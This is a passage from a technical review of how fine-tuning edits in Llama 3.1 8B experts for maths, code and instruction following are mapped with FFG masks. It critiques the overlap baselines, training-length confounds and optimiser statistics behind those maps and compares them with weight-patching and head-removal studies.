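With equal densities, this gives:

| Density of each mask | Kept by all three | Reverted by all three | Overlap of any two |
|---|---|---|---|
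| 1% | 0.0001% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 25% |
| 82% | 55.1% | 0.6% | 69% |

Overlap in the last column is again the number of shared edits divided by the number found in either mask. The overlap expected by chance depends on the masks' density in the matrix being compared, which can be far from 40%. The bottom row uses the density of the maths mask in the fifth-layer value matrix. Mahdavinia and colleagues found the most overlap among kept edits in the value and output matrices of layers 1 to 16, but the masks are densest there, so unrelated masks would also overlap heavily. Panigrahi and colleagues found almost no overlap between task masks in RoBERTa, but those masks held only about 0.01% of the weights, so unrelated masks would hardly have overlapped either.

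In the first layer's query and key matrices, all three masks revert the same 97.8% of entries. Mahdavinia and colleagues call this "extremely high overlap", but three unrelated masks at 1% density would share 97.0% by chance. The reported densities don't have enough decimal places to show whether chance also explains the remaining gap. If the maths, code and instruction-following masks had densities of 1%, 0.8% and 0.5%, which would fit their order in the other layers, chance alone would give 97.7%.

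The stronger evidence is that the kept edits form nearly the same columns for all three skills. Two random sets of 41 columns, the number that 1% of the query matrix would fill, would share only 0.4 columns on average, so chance can't explain the near-identical sets. The 97.8% figure doesn't reflect this overlap. If each mask kept a random third of the edits in the same 123 columns, the shared reverted area would be 97.9%, almost the same as for the scattered masks with unequal densities.

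The columns show only the edits that FFG keeps. The magnitude mask keeps about 30% of the edits in the same query matrix, so fine-tuning evidently changed many other columns too. Mahdavinia and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the columns that fine-tuning updates only a very sparse subset of the embedding's features.

### A better baseline than random masks

Models with a common origin can easily overlap more than chance predicts. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a language model with 410 million weights from scratch and ranked its neurons by their estimated effect on each of 14 tasks. Before the first training step, when the weights were still random, the top 1% of neurons for two closely related grammar tasks already overlapped by 15.3%, about 15 times as much as chance would predict. Li and Li therefore use a higher baseline, the 4.2% overlap they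 measured between other pairs of grammar tasks. The 15.3% overlap is only 3.6 times that baseline.

A significance test does not solve the problem either. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares the important attention heads in base and instruction-tuned models, calculates the exact probability that two random sets of the same size would overlap as much as the real ones. This is good practice for sets of ten heads, but in a matrix of 16.8 million weights, almost any shared influence on the experts would make the overlap statistically significant.

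A more useful baseline is the overlap between two experts trained on the *same* skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this for preference training, starting from the Tülu 3 model that had learned all the skills together. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 36.7% by chance. When they changed the training data instead, 67.1% of the smaller set of changed weights were also in the larger set, compared with the same 36.7% by chance. Changing the dataset therefore left at least as much overlap as changing only the seed. The comparison isn't exact, since the smaller set may consist mostly of weights that any training would change, but it shows that an overlap between a maths mask and a code mask means little on its own.

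A different measure does pick up the data. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and compared the 16 strongest directions in each matrix of edits. A score of 1 means that two runs used identical directions:

| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
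| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random directions | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |

The top row shows that the data influences the edits, strongly in SmolLM2 and rather weakly in Qwen. Without it, the bottom two rows would suggest that fine-tuning does much the same thing whatever the data.

The Llama maps have no equivalent of that top row. Mahdavinia and colleagues trained two code experts on the same data with different learning-rate schedules, but compared only the experts' curvature, which was almost identical. Comparing their masks as well would show how much two maps of the same skill can differ.

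### The split from layer 17

In the value and output matrices, the three masks look alike and mostly patternless through layer 16. From layer 17 to the last layer, each map divides into a region where the masks overlap heavily and a region where they hardly overlap. The query and key matrices in these layers divide in the same way. (A fainter version of the split also appears in layers 1 and 2, and then vanishes.)

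Each head has its own columns in the output matrix, so a region of the map can correspond to a group of heads. Mahdavinia and colleagues therefore interpret the high-overlap region as general-purpose heads and the low-overlap region as heads that specialise in one skill. They call the split "strong evidence" that specialised heads have formed.

Low overlap is a poor sign of specialisation, though, because unrelated sparse masks also produce it. Suppose the masks have these densities in two heads and keep edits at random within them:

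| | Maths | Code | Instructions | Kept by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 65% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Head B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |

Both heads would have almost no white on the map. Head A looks specialised in maths, while Head B has the same density for every skill and isn't specialised. Telling them apart requires the density of each mask in each head, which Mahdavinia and colleagues don't report.

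This interpretation would be more convincing if the regions' edges fell exactly on the boundaries between heads, which occur every 128 columns, and if the same heads stood out in all four attention matrices. The full masks would show whether both are true, but the published maps sample only about one column in 16, so each head is about eight columns wide in them. A head with many maths edits might still contribute little to the model's maths ability, so other researchers look for maths heads by switching heads off.

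Still, the change at layer 17 probably isn't due to chance. Chance can explain how much unrelated masks overlap at a given density, but not why a matrix divides into two distinct regions. It is unclear whether the division reflects the skills or another difference between the experts.

### Training length and learning rate

The three experts differ in much more than their skill:

| | Maths | Code | Instructions |
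|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 334,252 | 142,275 | 29,980 |
| Steps | about 2,600 | about 1,100 | 234 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rates added up over the run | 0.0065 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |

The last row shows roughly how far Adam could move a weight whose gradient always had the same sign. The instruction-following expert's weights could move less than a fifth as far as the maths expert's, even with twice the learning rate.

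In the attention matrices, the masks are densest for the expert with the longest training run and sparsest for the one with the shortest. The order is reversed in the late feed-forward matrices. With only three experts, this match with training length could easily be a coincidence, but it means the maps can't separate the effect of the skill from the effect of training length.

There is a plausible way for training length to produce the query and key result. The FFG score is roughly the square of a weight's total gradient over the run, with each step weighted by the learning rate. Take one weight with a gradient of 1 at every step, and another whose gradient is +30 or −30 at random. With the learning rate fixed at 1, their average scores are:

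| | 234 steps | 2,600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small, steady gradient | 55,000 | 6.8 million |
| Large, random gradient | 211,000 | 2.3 million |

A weight with steady gradients can rank below one with random gradients after a short training run and above it after a long one, even though the skill is the same. Steady gradients add up, so the score grows with the square of the number of steps, whereas random gradients partly cancel, so the score grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

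Query and key weights probably behave more like the steady weight, because the magnitude mask, which favours consistent gradients, keeps more of their edits than of any other type. A longer run should therefore make an FFG mask denser in the query and key matrices, whatever the expert is learning. The maths mask would then be the densest in those matrices, followed by code and then instruction following, as on the maps. Run length wouldn't explain why the maths mask is also slightly denser in the value and output matrices.

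Experiments on other models also suggest that training length matters. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on code in two separate runs, one of about 700 steps and one of about 1,850, the same number as for the instruction data. Stable rank, which is low when a matrix of edits has most of its size in one direction, was 0.020 higher after the longer run, whereas it had differed by less than 0.005 between instructions, Wikipedia and code. In SmolLM2, the longer run changed stable rank by 0.007, which was within the range of differences between kinds of data (0.005 to 0.014).

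In reinforcement learning, *PRISM* (2026) found that most of the total weight change came in the first 200 to 400 steps, while the set of changed weights kept expanding. Mukherjee and colleagues also saw the set grow, but it levelled off at around 20% of the weights. If supervised fine-tuning behaves similarly, the instruction-following expert stopped training while its edits were still spreading to more weights, and the maths expert kept training long after that point.

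The doubled learning rate seems a smaller problem. To a first approximation, it multiplies all of an expert's scores by four, which leaves their order unchanged. It could still alter the mask by moving the weights far enough to change the gradients.

Rounding could affect the instruction-following expert's short training run more. Developers usually publish weights in a 16-bit format, in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. By moving steadily, the instruction-following expert's weights could change by at most about ten times that gap. In Altaf's first experiments, which stored the weights in this format during training, 77–98% of them never changed. If Mahdavinia and colleagues calculated their edits from 16-bit weights, rounding would have erased many small edits, probably more in the instruction-following expert than in the maths expert.

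One extra training run would help test whether training length explains the difference in density. A maths expert trained on 29,980 examples, at the instruction-following expert's learning rate, would need less than a tenth of the original number of steps. If its mask were still twice as dense in the query and key matrices, training length would no longer be a likely explanation.

### Another map of maths

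Hu, Zhou and colleagues located maths ability in very different parts of the model in *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025). They wanted to give LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, the maths ability of the text-only model ToRA-Code-7B. Both descend from Llama 2, so one model's edits can be added to the other. Adding all the maths edits lowered LLaVA's score on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, from 11.3% to 9.8%. Adding only the edits to matrices they had identified as maths-related raised it to 13.4%. Those matrices made up less than 10% of the model and were mostly feed-forward matrices in layers 17 to 31, with a few in layers 3 and 4.

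On the Llama 3.1 maps, the maths mask is the sparsest of the three in the late feed-forward matrices. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the Llama maps compare maths with other skills, and most of the maths mask's edits are probably still in feed-forward matrices.

The selection methods also measure different things. For each matrix, Hu and colleagues compare the strongest direction in the maths model's edits with the strongest direction in LLaVA's edits, and select the whole matrix if the two are similar enough. FFG doesn't compare the expert with another model, so an edit that was essential for maths but unlike anything in LLaVA would score well under FFG and fail Hu and colleagues' test. Their test could also select a change that both models had picked up from learning to answer questions in a chat, even if it had nothing to do with maths.

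The label "maths" is also imprecise for ToRA-Code, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama, so its edits relative to Llama 2 include all of Code Llama's training on code. The choice of matrices doesn't seem to matter much either. Hu and colleagues varied the similarity threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in the full method, which also rescales and projects the edits, and the MathVerse score stayed between 14.4% and 15.3%.

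Adding every maths edit also cut LLaVA's score on reading text in images from 47.5% to 23.5%, so a smaller addition might help simply by doing less damage. Adding a random tenth of the matrices would test that.

The base model may affect where the largest changes appear as much as the method does. *TopoTuner* (2026) fine-tuned several models on GSM8K's school maths problems and ranked their attention matrices by how far the weights had moved relative to their starting values. The value and output matrices moved most in Llama 3.1 8B, while the query and key matrices moved most in Qwen3-8B. Dividing by the starting value gives weights near zero a lot of influence, which may explain why Llama's order is the opposite of the magnitude mask's. Since the largest relative changes for the same skill can be in different matrices in two models of similar size, the maths mask's extra density in Llama's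 query and key matrices may not carry over to other models.

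## Why the maps look structured

The maps for maths, code and instruction following share most of their visible structure. All three have bands along rows and columns, almost no kept edits in the first layer's query and key matrices, and many in the middle layers' value and output matrices. A pattern that appears for three different skills may come from the base model or the optimiser. The most likely source is v, the second moment in the FFG score, because the magnitude masks, which don't use v, have much weaker bands.

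### Different experts, similar curvature

Mahdavinia and colleagues drew heatmaps of √v for every matrix in each expert. The heatmaps for the maths and code experts have bright bands in the same rows and columns, in every layer and weight type. If v measures curvature, a bright column means the loss is sensitive to all the weights that multiply one input number, and a bright row means it is sensitive to all the weights that compute one output number. In the value matrix of layer 11, the largest curvature within each expert is about 10,000 times the smallest, but at almost every weight the curvature differs between the two experts by a factor of less than 5.

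This comparison may make the experts look more alike than they are. The factor of 10,000 depends on only the two most extreme weights, and most weights are probably much closer together. If both figures describe √v, as the heatmaps do, then v could differ between the experts by a factor of up to 25. But some of the difference is probably harmless, because the code expert had much larger gradients overall than the maths expert, and multiplying all of an expert's v by a constant doesn't change its ranking.

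As a control, Mahdavinia and colleagues trained two code experts on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. One lowered the rate along a cosine curve, and the other held it steady before lowering it. The ratio between the two experts' curvatures was close to 1 almost everywhere, so the team concludes that the larger differences between maths and code come from the task.

The control makes the schedule an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how much v would differ between two separate sets of code examples. Because v averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps, nearly the whole code run, two runs on the same examples should end with nearly the same v. The control also varied only one setting, whereas *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* found that batch size and weight decay affect the shape of the loss too.

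*Model Merging on Loss Landscapes* provides some indirect evidence from image classifiers. Its method weights experts by curvature, which can help only if their curvatures differ. The method beat a similar one without curvature weighting by 1.10 percentage points on one of the smaller models, but by only 0.06 on the largest. The paper suggests that the lead shrank because curvature is more uniform across tasks in larger models. If that is right, experts made from an eight-billion-parameter model could have very similar curvatures, but the lead could also have shrunk for other reasons.

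### Where the bands come from

A weight matrix W turns an input list x into an output list y = Wx. During training, each output number yᵢ receives an error signal δᵢ, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that number. For one token, the gradient of the weight in row i and column j is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ · xⱼ

All the weights in a row therefore share an output signal, and all the weights in a column share an input signal. If large squared output signals don't tend to coincide with large squared inputs, the average squared gradient is

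average of (δᵢxⱼ)² = (average of δᵢ²) × (average of xⱼ²)

(A real batch adds up the gradients of many tokens before squaring. The formula still holds approximately if the products between different tokens mostly cancel.)

In this small example, one output has an average squared signal of 9, one input has an average square of 100, and all the others are 1:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
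| Output 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 9 | 900 | 9 |
| Output 3 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

The large input produces a bright column and the large output signal produces a bright row, even though no individual weight is special. A table like this has rank one because each entry is a value for its row times a value for its column.

The experts probably share bands because they share a base model. A matrix's inputs come from earlier layers, which fine-tuning changes only slightly. If one input value is large for almost any text, its column will be bright whether the text is about maths or Python. The output signals depend more on the training data because they start from the model's errors, but they pass back through nearly the same later layers in every expert.

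Optimiser designers have known about this regularity for years. *Memory-Efficient Adaptive Optimization* (2019) describes "activation patterns", groups of gradient entries that have similar values on average, and finds similar patterns in the squared-gradient statistics. Its optimiser saves memory by keeping statistics for whole rows and columns instead of individual weights. Bands in v are therefore common in training and can be explained without reference to any skill the model has learned.

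### Compressing v to one number per row and column

Mahdavinia and colleagues use the same regularity to store v more cheaply. They save the sum of each row and each column, then estimate each entry as

vᵢⱼ ≈ (sum of row i) × (sum of column j) / (sum of the whole matrix)

For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 3.2 million numbers instead of eight billion and reduces the file from 29.9 GB to 12.6 MB.

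To justify the compression, they measured the stable rank of v, which is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that the best rank-one approximation accounts for. A rank-one matrix has a stable rank of 1. For the maths and code experts, the stable rank was below 1.3 in every layer, so a rank-one approximation accounts for more than three-quarters of the sum.

However, a low stable rank doesn't by itself show that there are bands. All the entries of v are positive, and a large table of random positive numbers has a stable rank of about

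1 + (standard deviation / mean)²

If all the weights in a matrix had almost the same v, the stable rank would be close to 1 even without bands. If the standard deviation equalled the mean and the values had no pattern, the stable rank would be about 2. A value below 1.3 is therefore good evidence of bands only if v also varies a lot within the matrix, which the heatmaps suggest it does. Stable rank also depends mostly on the largest entries, but the cut-off for a 40% mask falls among more ordinary ones.

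The same caution applies to *MLorc* (2025), which fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on four language tasks with AdamW and found that a few directions accounted for much of the second moment.

In the more practical test of merging, compressing v lowered the merged model's average score only slightly, although instruction following suffered more. At least for merging, most of the useful information in v seems to be in its row and column totals. A mask made from compressed v can still have fine detail within a matrix, but that detail has to come from the edits.

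### What the score measures under Adam

Adam divides every step by √v, which roughly cancels the v in the FFG score. The score is then roughly the square of the distance that plain SGD would have moved the weight given the same gradients, so an FFG mask approximates a magnitude mask for those SGD edits. A real SGD run would soon reach different weights and have different gradients, so its edits would not match exactly.

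This approximation assumes no weight decay and a steady v during training. The first is probably safe, because weight decay at a typical setting of 0.01 would move a weight of 0.02 by about 0.000001 over the whole maths run. The assumption about v is weaker. If √v was twice as large early in training as at the end, the early gradients count half as much in the score as they would under SGD.

The approximation doesn't depend on whether v measures curvature, so the doubts about calibration and the empirical Fisher don't undermine the interpretation of the score that it provides. Under that interpretation, FFG keeps the edits to the weights that training pushed hardest overall. These can include weights that mattered for the skill, but also weights whose gradients are so large that even random fluctuations in them add up to a large total.

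### Why SGD might give sparser skills than AdamW

The same reasoning could explain why Panigrahi and colleagues found sparse grafts in classifiers trained with SGD but not in those trained with AdamW. For a small step, moving a weight lowers the loss by about its gradient times the distance it moves. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the reduction is proportional to the square of the gradient. The reduction is only proportional to the gradient under AdamW, which moves weights by similar distances whatever their gradients.

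Take a model in which 100 weights have a steady gradient of 100 and a million weights have a steady gradient of 0.1:

| | Loss reduction from the 100 weights | From the million | Share from the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Adam | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% |

The two rows use different units, so only the shares are comparable. A mask with 0.01% density could keep almost all of the improvement after SGD, but no mask that small could after Adam, because the improvement came from small contributions all over the model. FFG would still rank the best 100 weights first, whereas a magnitude mask wouldn't separate them from the rest. This would fit with FFG's lead over magnitude masks being largest at low density.

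This explanation also fits the effect of the ℓ1 penalty, which restored sparse grafts under AdamW. The penalty pulls every weight towards its original value with the same force, so it can hold back weights with small gradients while those with large gradients keep moving. But the explanation doesn't account for the sparse grafts that Panigrahi and colleagues also found in their multi-task model, which they trained with AdamW and no penalty.

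There is better evidence from reinforcement learning that Adam's division by √v spreads out the changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths with four optimisers:

| Optimiser | Divides by √v? | Uses momentum? | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 8.7% |
| RMSProp | yes | no | 13.5% |
| SGD with momentum | no | yes | 0.01% |
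| SGD | no | no | 0.01% |

Momentum, the running average of gradients, had little effect on how many weights changed, while dividing by √v made training change hundreds of times as many. The SGD and AdamW models performed about equally well, averaging 55.8 and 55.6 when answers had the same length limit as in training. But SGD's few changes were spread across all the layers, so a skill can need very few edits without having an obvious location.

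Supervised fine-tuning might behave differently. In the same study, the standard deviation of √v was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. The team sees this as a sign that Adam's scaling matters less in reinforcement learning. But the effect of the scaling depends on how much √v varies relative to its average, and √v was also smaller overall in reinforcement learning.

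### A map made from noise

Suppose the gradients contain no information about any skill. At every step, each weight's gradient is random and averages zero, and weights differ only in the typical size of their gradients. Then v settles at the square of that size, and dividing by √v cancels the size out, so all the weights take random steps of the same typical length.

With a learning rate that rises and falls linearly, as it did for the Llama experts, the typical edit would be

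peak learning rate × √(number of steps / 3)

The real edits should fall somewhere between this and the edit from a gradient that never changes sign:

| | Maths | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical edit from noise alone | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 0.00009 |
| Edit from a gradient that never changes sign | 0.0065 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |

Mahdavinia and colleagues have released their experts, so anyone can compare the real edits with these figures. Rounding would complicate the comparison, because the gaps between neighbouring 16-bit values are often about as large as an edit caused by noise.

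Since the typical edit would be the same for every weight, the average FFG score would be proportional to v. The resulting map would look far from random. If the random edits follow a bell curve, the share that FFG keeps depends on v like this:

| v, compared with the level at which FFG keeps 40% | Share of edits kept |
|---|---|
| 1/30 | 0.0004% |
| 1/10 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 93% |

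A row of 4,096 weights at the lowest level would be empty about 98% of the time. Because v has bands, the map would have bands too, and experts with similar v would have them in the same places. Their masks would also overlap more than expected by chance, even though none of the experts had learned anything.

The contrast between matrices in the real maths map could come mostly from v. FFG keeps 1% of the edits in the first layer's query matrix and 82% in the fifth layer's value matrix. If the edits within each matrix follow a bell curve and v is constant there, typical scores are about 130 times higher in the value matrix. The magnitude mask, which depends only on the size of the edits, keeps 30% and 42% in the same two matrices. By the same calculation, the typical squared edit is only about 1.7 times larger in the value matrix, so v would have to be nearly 80 times larger there. These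 figures are rough because real matrices have bands, but the difference in edit size seems much too small to explain the contrast.

### Where the noise model fails

The noise model is wrong as a description of training, because the experts did learn. It also wrongly predicts that a 40% magnitude mask would keep almost exactly 40% of every matrix, because it assumes all edits have the same typical size. The maths expert's mask keeps between 28% and 55%, depending on the matrix, so gradients must have been more consistent in some matrices than in others. Still, if the edits follow a bell curve, this range means that typical edit sizes differ by less than a factor of two between matrices, which is close to uniform.

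Altaf compared real edits with random ones more directly. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest direction in each matrix of edits from instruction training accounted for 4.2% of the total squared size on average, compared with 0.6% for random matrices. But the edits were most concentrated after training on Wikipedia text with its words shuffled, where the strongest direction accounted for 9% in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2-360M. Shuffled text teaches little beyond how common each word is, so edits can be strongly structured even when the model learns no useful skill.

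Another of Altaf's controls separates the training text from what the model learns from it. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Altaf trained one copy of Qwen on real preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, no better than guessing. Yet the strongest directions in their edits overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two runs on real preferences with different seeds and data samples. Both figures are far above chance.

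The result suggests that the main directions of the edits depend much more on the training text than on what the model learns from it. This might not hold for stronger training, because the two preference runs shared half of their labels and the model learned the preferences only modestly in the first. Altaf's earlier comparison, in which instructions, Wikipedia and code led to somewhat different directions, is consistent with this finding. The maths map may also partly reflect the equations, digits and long worked solutions in the text, whether or not the model became better at maths.

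### Evidence of the skill in the masks

The clearest evidence connecting the positions of edits with particular tasks comes from the multi-task model of Panigrahi and colleagues, in which each mask mainly helped its own task and similar ones. Each mask kept a subset of the same edits, so only the positions of the kept edits could have made the difference. However, those masks came from a search that used task data, so the result doesn't show that FFG's scores capture the same information.

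FFG's advantage over magnitude masks at low density shows that v helps to choose useful edits, but not that the useful information in v is specific to the skill. Grafting copies an expert's values at the chosen positions, and those values may carry the skill even if the positions come from bands that all the experts share. For example, v could simply identify weights that strongly affect the output for almost any text. Keeping the maths or code expert's edits at those weights would then preserve much of that expert's skill.

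The curvature may also contain some task information, since v differed much more between maths and code than between the two code experts. The different densities of the three masks are consistent with this too, although the experts also trained for different lengths of time.

### Bands that come from the base model

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of the base model directly. They compared five models that others had trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. They marked every weight that had changed in its stored 16-bit form. In the one layer for which they give figures, the overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight type, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The changed weights formed bands along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along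 columns in the output matrix. In a separate run, the bands appeared early and stayed in place while the number of changed weights grew.

The team then changed some attention weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In one layer, they rotated the value and output matrices, which mixes the numbers passing between them and then undoes the mixing. In the other, they also reordered the heads. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high in all the others.

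Reordering the heads is a weak test, because a band would move with its head and the positions would no longer match. The rotation is more informative because it leaves every head in place. It shows that where the bands appear depends on how the base model's weights happen to be arranged, even when the model's behaviour and the training stay the same.

This evidence doesn't transfer directly to the Llama maps. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all the stored weights and tends to change different ones than reinforcement learning does. The apparent sparsity of their masks also largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, because many changes had been too small to register in the 16-bit format. But the study shows that the base model can cause bands to recur across different training data.

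### The missing controls

Three comparisons would help separate the skill from everything else, but Mahdavinia and colleagues did not run them, and no other published study appears to have run them on FFG masks.

| Control | Result that would tie the map to maths | Nearest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second maths expert with a new seed and new examples | The two maths masks overlap much more than maths and code masks do | Altaf, on directions; Mukherjee and colleagues, on changed weights |
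| Train an expert on shuffled data | Its mask has clearly different bands and densities | Altaf, on rank and direction |
| Score the maths edits with the code expert's v | The mask changes and the graft gets worse at maths | None |

The second maths expert and the code expert should train for the same number of steps as the first maths expert. Otherwise, a difference between the masks could again come from training length.

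Pairing each maths problem with the solution to another would make better shuffled data than scrambling the words. The model would still see ordinary mathematical text, but it would have much less chance to learn how problems lead to solutions. If the mask barely changed, the map would mostly reflect the text rather than the skill of solving problems.

Using another expert's v requires no training, since Mahdavinia and colleagues saved v for every expert. The outcome isn't obvious, even though the experts' curvatures look similar. In a matrix with constant v and bell-shaped edits, about 65% of the scores would lie within a factor of 5 of the cut-off for a 40% mask. A fivefold difference in v could therefore move many edits across the cut-off, and it would be useful to know whether this lowers the graft's maths score.

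A simulated noise map would show the bands and densities that the maths expert's v produces alone. It would take little more work to replace every maths edit with a random number of the same typical size and score these numbers with the real v. The resulting map would be a fairer baseline for the real one than a mask that keeps 40% of the edits everywhere.

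## Checking the maps by swapping weights and removing heads

Experiments on whole components can check the FFG maps separately, because they don't rely on Adam's second moment or any other estimate of curvature. Some researchers copy a component's fine-tuned weights into another model and test whether that model gains the skill. Others switch off a component in a finished model and test whether the model loses the skill. The two tests can give different results for the same component. For example, an attention head that fine-tuning never changed has no fine-tuned weights to copy, but the model may still need that head to perform the skill.

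### Copying one head or neuron at a time

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions by copying the fine-tuned weights of one attention head or neuron at a time into the base model. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the wide middle of the feed-forward part. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix, 12,288 weights in all. For a head, they copied its blocks of the query and output matrices, about a million weights. They left out the key and value matrices because several heads can share them.

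A single neuron is unlikely to make a base model follow an instruction, so Sun and colleagues measured an internal signal instead of the task score. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one token. The result was a direction that stands for the instruction. They measured it at the layer where adding the direction to the base model did most to make the model comply. If F is the similarity between a model's residual stream at that point and the direction, a component's score is the average over prompts of

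[F(base with copied weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model, and 0.3 in the base model after copying in one neuron from the tuned model. That neuron scores 0.25 because copying it closes a quarter of the gap.

### Shallow neurons and middle-layer heads

For the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, the high-scoring components were mostly neurons in shallow layers. Sun and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies a component's *output* from the tuned model instead of its weights. This identified heads in the middle layers and some nearby neurons, and the two lists overlapped little.

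A head can output the right signal because earlier layers supply it. Copying the head's output then copies the signal, but copying its weights into a base model that lacks the signal achieves little. Tests on groups of components fit this explanation. Switching off a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of the lost performance. The shallow neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons are the likely source of the instruction signal and that the heads gather and route it. The heads also attended more to the instruction's words in the tuned model than in the base model.

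The weak recovery from heads may be partly because Weight Patching doesn't copy their value weights. FFG keeps its highest share of edits in the value and output matrices. If fine-tuning mainly changed the content a head extracts, Weight Patching would understate the head's role as a source. Copying four heads together with the key and value weights they share would test this.

To connect the two lists, the team took the top 20 heads from activation patching and traced which neurons' edits best supported each head's input. On average, 34–37% of these neurons were also on the Weight Patching list, depending on the model. This is some evidence of a link between the neurons and the heads. But the tracing score also multiplies the neurons' edits by a gradient derived from the instruction signal, so the two sets of neurons would probably overlap somewhat even without such a link.

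### A fast approximation that gets worse with size

Testing every neuron exactly takes a long time, so Sun and colleagues also estimated the change in F from its slope in the base model:

change in F ≈ sum of (edit × slope of F along that weight)

This estimate is the same kind of product that guides learned masks and that FFG leaves out. Here the slope is that of F rather than the loss, and it is measured in the base model, so there is no reason to expect it to be zero. Unlike an FFG score, the estimate can be negative, which happens when an edit weakens the signal.

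| Model | Agreement on top 20 heads | Agreement on top 1,000 neurons | Exact test of neurons | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The approximation is far better than guessing, since two random sets of 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would share about 0.2% of their neurons. But nearly half of the neurons it selects in that model are wrong according to the exact test.

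All these results come from six IFEval tasks: avoiding commas, adding a title, writing several sections, using quotation marks, highlighting sections and answering in capitals. The other IFEval tasks gave directions too weak to use. Instructions that a model represents along one clear direction may also be easier to trace to a few neurons, so these six tasks could make instruction following look more localized than it is. The important neurons differed even among the six, and copying the top 2,000 neurons for one task usually helped that task most.

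Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge experts based on Llama 2 13B, weighting each expert more heavily in the components where it scored highest. Their method had the best average in three of four combinations. However, the merged code and instruction model scored 54.0 on IFEval, while the instruction expert alone scored 35.5. Merging evidently did more than preserve the instruction expert's skill, so the result is only indirect evidence that the scores found the right components.

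### Do the shallow neurons contradict FFG?

In the FFG maps, the instruction-following mask stands out in the feed-forward matrices of layers 23 to 31, not in the shallow layers. Much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues comes from where they measured the signal. A component that runs after the measuring point can't affect that signal, so its score is zero however much it helps the model follow instructions.

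They therefore tested later components separately, measuring how far copying them moved the next-token predictions towards the tuned model's. Late neurons were important, since switching them off quickly destroyed performance and restoring them recovered much of it. This agrees with FFG's dense late feed-forward matrices.

The shallow neurons are harder to compare because FFG keeps relatively few edits in the earliest layers. But 1,000 neurons hold only 0.15% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B, too few to show up in the density of whole matrices. Counting how many edits to these neurons the instruction-following mask keeps would be a direct test, though the two studies used differently trained models.

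In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) looked for the layer after which a model no longer depends on the instruction's words. They took two prompts that differed in one keyword, such as which entry to look up in a list, and swapped the keyword's residual stream between them at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models, swaps often changed the answer up to a certain layer, but rarely after it. Swaps at the prompt's last token began to affect the answer only after that layer.

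Pola and Balasubramanian interpret this layer as the point where the model starts carrying out the instruction. It could also just be where heads have finished moving the keyword's content to other tokens, which would fit the routing heads of Sun and colleagues. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning created the pattern.

### Finding important heads from random removals

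Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. To find five important ones, a researcher could switch off each head in turn, keep the most damaging one off and repeat, but this takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed only 100 for maths. In each evaluation they switched off a different set of about 20 heads and recorded the score on 100 GSM8K problems. They then looked for head effects x that explained the scores y:

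yᵢ ≈ β + Σ Φᵢⱼxⱼ

Here β is the score with no heads removed, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in evaluation i and 0 otherwise. With 1,024 unknown effects and 100 scores, countless solutions fit equally well. Bair and colleagues chose one with a Lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the effects and so sets most of them to zero:

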